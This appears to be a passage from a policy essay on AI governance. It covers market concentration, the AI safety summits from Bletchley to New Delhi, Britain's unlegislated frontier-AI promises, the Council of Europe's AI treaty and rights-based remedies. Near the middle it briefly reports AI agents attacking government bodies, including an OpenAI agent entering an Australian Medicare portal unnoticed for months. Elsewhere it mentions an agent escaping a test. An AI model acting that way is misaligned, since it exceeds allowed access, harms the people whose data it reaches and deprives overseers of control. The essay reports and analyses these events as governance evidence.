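Leslie and Perini's account of concentrated power fits fairly well with fierce competition, because they write of a few large corporations and never of one. A small group can compete fiercely, especially if each member expects the winner to take nearly everything. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes the rush to market to this belief. The belief has some basis. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the think tank RAND found that the market for foundation models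 has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. On this account, companies rush because they expect the market to become concentrated, and they compete to dominate it.

The cause of the haste matters most for choosing a remedy. More competitors would help if concentration itself caused it, but might well make it worse if the cause was a race between companies. In that case, competition law could also hinder a joint slowdown, since it restricts agreements between rivals. The evidence from 2022 to 2026 better supports the race explanation. Breaking up the largest companies might still reduce their control over infrastructure and influence on politics, but there is little reason to think it would slow them down.

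### Whether a few companies are easier to supervise

Concentration may even help regulators, because a government can inspect five developers more easily than five thousand and can monitor the chips they need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the best-known case for this. As Akimitsu summarises it, computing power suits regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and because very few companies produce it. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, as anyone can copy them unseen. The EU already uses computing power when deciding which models fall under its strictest rules.

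But the five best-resourced developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so supervising them would leave most of it unsupervised. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication. Most governments also have no control over the narrowest points in the supply chain. A regulator in Nairobi has no authority over TSMC or ASML, and the governments that do have some leverage use it against each other. In 2024 China banned exports of gallium to the United States. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would hardly matter, but a manufacturer cannot make the chip without it. This kind of control is very effective in rivalry between states but does little for someone harmed by a chatbot.

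Large companies can also influence their regulators. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. A few large companies are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones, but they are also better able to coordinate their lobbying, hire a regulator's best staff and threaten to build elsewhere. Officials can estimate a data centre's size from its electricity use without the owner's help, but to judge what its models can do, they need access that the developers control and experts whom the developers often employ or fund.

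## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and the case for rights-based policy

Britain asked AI companies for access to their models rather than requiring it by law. On 1 and 2 November 2023, it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, to discuss "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, sent delegations. Executives of the leading AI companies, researchers and a few civil society groups also attended. If Leslie and Perini are right about the governance crisis, the summit's results should show it.

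### What governments agreed in late 2023

In the Bletchley Declaration, the 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration placed no duties on anyone. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the main developers that public bodies should help test new models before and after release. This agreement was not legally binding either. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do the testing, and the summit commissioned a shared scientific report on the risks.

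Two days before the summit, the G7 published a set of principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both came out of the Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency in May 2023. Under the code, which is voluntary, developers should look for risks before release, publish their models' limits and invest in security. Since 2025 the OECD has published voluntary reports from companies, which at least lets outsiders compare what the companies say they do.

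### Rhetoric and results

Leslie, Ashurst and fifteen others, not including Perini, make the sharpest criticism of these meetings in a 2024 companion paper, *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*. They contrast the officials' talk of a crossroads, at which one generation would choose between great public good and irreparable harm, with the voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" institutes that the officials produced. They judge these measures "vastly out of sync" with the problem. Their argument holds whether or not the danger was real, because the officials either did far too little about a threat they believed in or misled the public about one they didn't.

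In the companion paper, Leslie and colleagues also criticize the summit for leaving out the question of who controls AI: "Who actually has their hands on the wheel?" They consider this more fundamental than safety testing. A company could pass every test and still decide alone what to build, when to release it and who bears the consequences. Leslie and Perini treat centralization as one of several things that made the shock worse, while control is the companion paper's main concern.

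The charge of silence is somewhat overstated. The Bletchley Declaration did mention human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, though it did not address who should own or direct the technology. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had already complained in an open letter that the organisers were marginalising the workers and communities most affected by AI.

Cheung found that framing AI as a threat to humanity changed British policy, which helps to explain how the agenda came about. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes Britain's "pro-innovation" strategy before ChatGPT, under which existing regulators lightly supervised the uses of AI but not the underlying models. The government then held a summit and set up an institute, but passed no law on developing frontier models. The framing can't be the reason for the missing law, since Britain had declined to regulate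 models before anyone in government was talking about extinction. But it may have made the lack of a law easier to accept, because a summit looks like action.

### The case for starting with the worst risks

If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or if people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, rules written afterwards would be of little use. Testing teams and treaties also take years to set up, so a government that waits for proof of danger may start too late. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) told the US Senate that July that AI had introduced risks, some of them potentially catastrophic on a global scale, and that there had been "comparatively little investment" in protecting against them.

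On this view, the summit deserves credit for the work it started. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says he chaired the scientific report, which involved more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The newsletter Obsolete compares the project to the United Nations' climate panel. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. A country with no AI laboratory of its own can use such a report to check what companies and rival governments tell it.

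Bengio also wrote for the Policy Forum that Leslie co-edited, which makes it hard to sort these people into separate ethics and safety camps. Bengio (2024), in *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends national regulation, international agreements and public research, some of it classified. He also says powerful systems need strong democratic control, whether companies or governments hold them. At the Forum's launch, Queen Mary University of London reported, Leslie named the possible weaponisation of generative AI as needing immediate attention. Bengio calls the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one. That seems right about the risks, but a two-day summit has limited time to cover both, and classified research is difficult to reconcile with public control.

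### When the agenda changed

Later summits offer a rough check on whether the focus on frontier AI was to blame for the weak results. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept Bletchley's agenda, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set themselves.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, describes the February 2025 summit in Paris as a turn from caution to "boosterism" that exposed deep divisions. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, an angry blog post, complains that the draft statement covered market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity but ignored catastrophic risk. Those topics are much closer to the companion paper's concerns than anything at Bletchley. Dozens of governments and companies promised open and sustainable AI for the "public interest",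 according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, but again nobody took on a legal duty, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. AIAL's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, by a speaker on the summit's public-interest panel, reports hardly any discussion of how large technology companies and powerful governments were undoing progress on rights.

Replacing the frontier agenda with a public-interest agenda at the Paris summit therefore produced no stronger commitments. This counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe kept the results voluntary. It doesn't weaken the companion paper's deeper point that governments avoid the question of control, since they avoided it in Paris despite a more promising agenda. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, also produced voluntary pledges.

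### Britain's missing law

As host of the first summit, Britain had the best opportunity to turn the summit's warnings into law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to keep that promise. Labour won the election, but by November 2026 Britain still had no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, listed ten gaps. The government could not make developers give access to a model or report incidents, and it could not stop a release. The AI Security Institute, as the safety institute is now called, is "not a regulator", and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it sees a model before the public does.

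Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to back a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain had effectively banned it already, because the country lacks the power and data centres and because copyright law forbids training on unlicensed work. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer who copies unlicensed work risks a civil suit, which is different from a ban. In the leading British case, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because it had no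 evidence that this took place in Britain.

The government prefers an international agreement, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that a domestic law comes second. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes its four guardrails: people could tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks, independent experts would check them, and AI would stay out of the hands of bad actors. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House commentary from December, Krasodomski (2026) agrees that Britain can lead on this through the G20, but only with the United States and China on board. That is a demanding condition, since both countries signed the declaration at Bletchley but it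 imposed no duties.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the most revealing reason. He rejected a legal duty to test models before release because Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the Institute could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator. This strongly supports the companion paper, because an elected government held back from regulating a few foreign companies that might withhold their products. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, disagrees with Reynolds and holds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The government may not be entirely sure of its position, since in October it proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies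 anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

The Institute has turned out better than "light-touch" suggests. It found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute warned, in a letter Burnham cited to MPs on 30 November, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thought, though this was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI the same day. Defenders of Bletchley can therefore point to a public body with the skill to find a danger and a prime minister who listened, though the Institute has no power to act on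 its findings.

### Misbehaving agents and companies that ask for rules

Some of the frontier risks materialized in 2026. Breese lists reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor.

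These incidents support the people who wanted governments to study loss of control in 2023, when many critics thought it a distraction. They also support Leslie and Perini, because a company that had made voluntary safety commitments left a government uninformed for three months. An agent in a health database raises both of the concerns that Breese says legislators are caught between, preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. A duty to report incidents quickly would help with both.

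Some heads of AI laboratories now ask for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress also drew criticism. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

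Whether such a proposal amounts to regulatory capture depends on whom it burdens. Compulsory testing costs small developers proportionately more than large ones, so it can protect the leading developers. A power to stop the most advanced training runs would mainly restrict those leading developers. Amodei's plan contains both, so Sacks's label is too simple. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, sensibly argues that governments should take an earlier warning from Anthropic seriously but not let it entrench American laboratories or sharpen the rivalry with China.

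The companies' appeals strengthen the argument that the risks are severe, since the people making the appeals know the models best and would bear some of the cost. But the appeals don't answer the companion paper's objection, because the companies are again setting the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* makes the same criticism of an open letter signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The letter called for guardrails and new institutions without saying who would fund or control them, and gave nobody a specific obligation.

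### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, based its approach to AI on people's rights instead of models' capabilities. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. The convention is a useful comparison with Bletchley because it is a treaty, so countries that ratify it accept legal duties.

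Such a country must make sure that AI, from design to retirement, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to challenge its use or a decision based on it, and they must have somewhere to complain. The country must also ensure that a system's risks are assessed repeatedly, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

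The treaty's exemptions are wide. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country may either apply those duties or take "other appropriate measures", a compromise that leaves the treatment of OpenAI or Google largely to national governments. National defence is outside the treaty, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The treaty also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. That condition is important because it means the treaty would probably cover an agent that escapes from a test and enters a public database.

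Enforcement is also weak, because the treaty has no court of its own and countries report to one another at a conference of the parties. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including three members of the Council. A year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, none had ratified it.

Leslie and others at the Turing Institute wrote a primer on AI and human rights in 2021 for the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty. They then proposed a way of assessing risks that became HUDERIA, a method that the Council's AI committee adopted in November 2024 but that no country has to use. Assessors first check the system and its setting for warning signs. They identify the people it could harm and consult them. They then rate each possible harm by its severity, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is, and plan how to reduce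 it. They repeat the process as the system changes.

HUDERIA works well for a welfare office buying fraud-detection software, because the claimants are easy to find and consult. It is less suited to a foundation model, because nobody could list every setting where the model would be used or everyone it would affect. HUDERIA's reversibility rating would give great weight to a catastrophe, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely one is.

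### Rights, inclusion and public control

Leslie and Perini's account of why governments were unready suggests fairly modest remedies. Governments should enforce existing laws, staff their regulators properly, open up standard-setting and stop accepting promises in place of rules. A single country could do all of this for a small fraction of what companies spend on one model. The weakness of this approach, as Reynolds described, is that even a well-staffed regulator needs a company to hand over the model.

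The Council of Europe's answer is rights with remedies, and several others have arrived at something similar. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes a digital rights framework among five approaches that it thinks may have to work together, alongside a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. The McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* proposes a right to know when a model has been used to judge you, a right to appeal, and a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm. Such rights are easy to add because courts and regulators already exist to enforce them. They work best when an identifiable person faces an identifiable decision. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model was used, and a right of appeal is worthless after an irreversible disaster.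 The duty on developers that the committee describes fits those risks much better.

The companion paper calls for "community-led agenda-setting". Tech Policy Press also criticises the executives' letter for its narrow geographic range. The Policy Forum's launch widened the conversation somewhat by including speakers from AfroLeadership in Cameroon and the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, according to Queen Mary University of London. Including more people takes little money but a lot of time, and taking part in a discussion does not give them a vote on the outcome. Villagers in Pakistan cannot test whether a model can design a pathogen, but testing only measures a risk, and someone must still decide how much of it is acceptable. The committee thinks a government answerable to Parliament should make that decision. People in countries without a leading laboratory have no such parliament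 to appeal to when the developer is in California, so there is a strong case for including them in this decision, even for the most technical risks.

The most radical proposal appears only in the companion paper, whose seventeen authors want to recast AI as a "global public utility" under democratic control. Countries have long treated water and electricity as public utilities, either by owning the supplier or by setting its prices and duties. Doing the same with AI would give the public direct control over it. This would be difficult globally because, while a water company has a regulator with power over its territory, no body has power over both American and Chinese developers, and neither government shows any wish to create one. Buying the leading companies, or building public rivals to them, would cost more than most countries could pay.

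A utility normally has to serve everyone who asks, but safety may require refusing access to a model that can break into computer systems. A public owner could refuse access, but it could also keep the best models for its army and intelligence services, which is why Bengio's demand for democratic control covers governments as well as companies.
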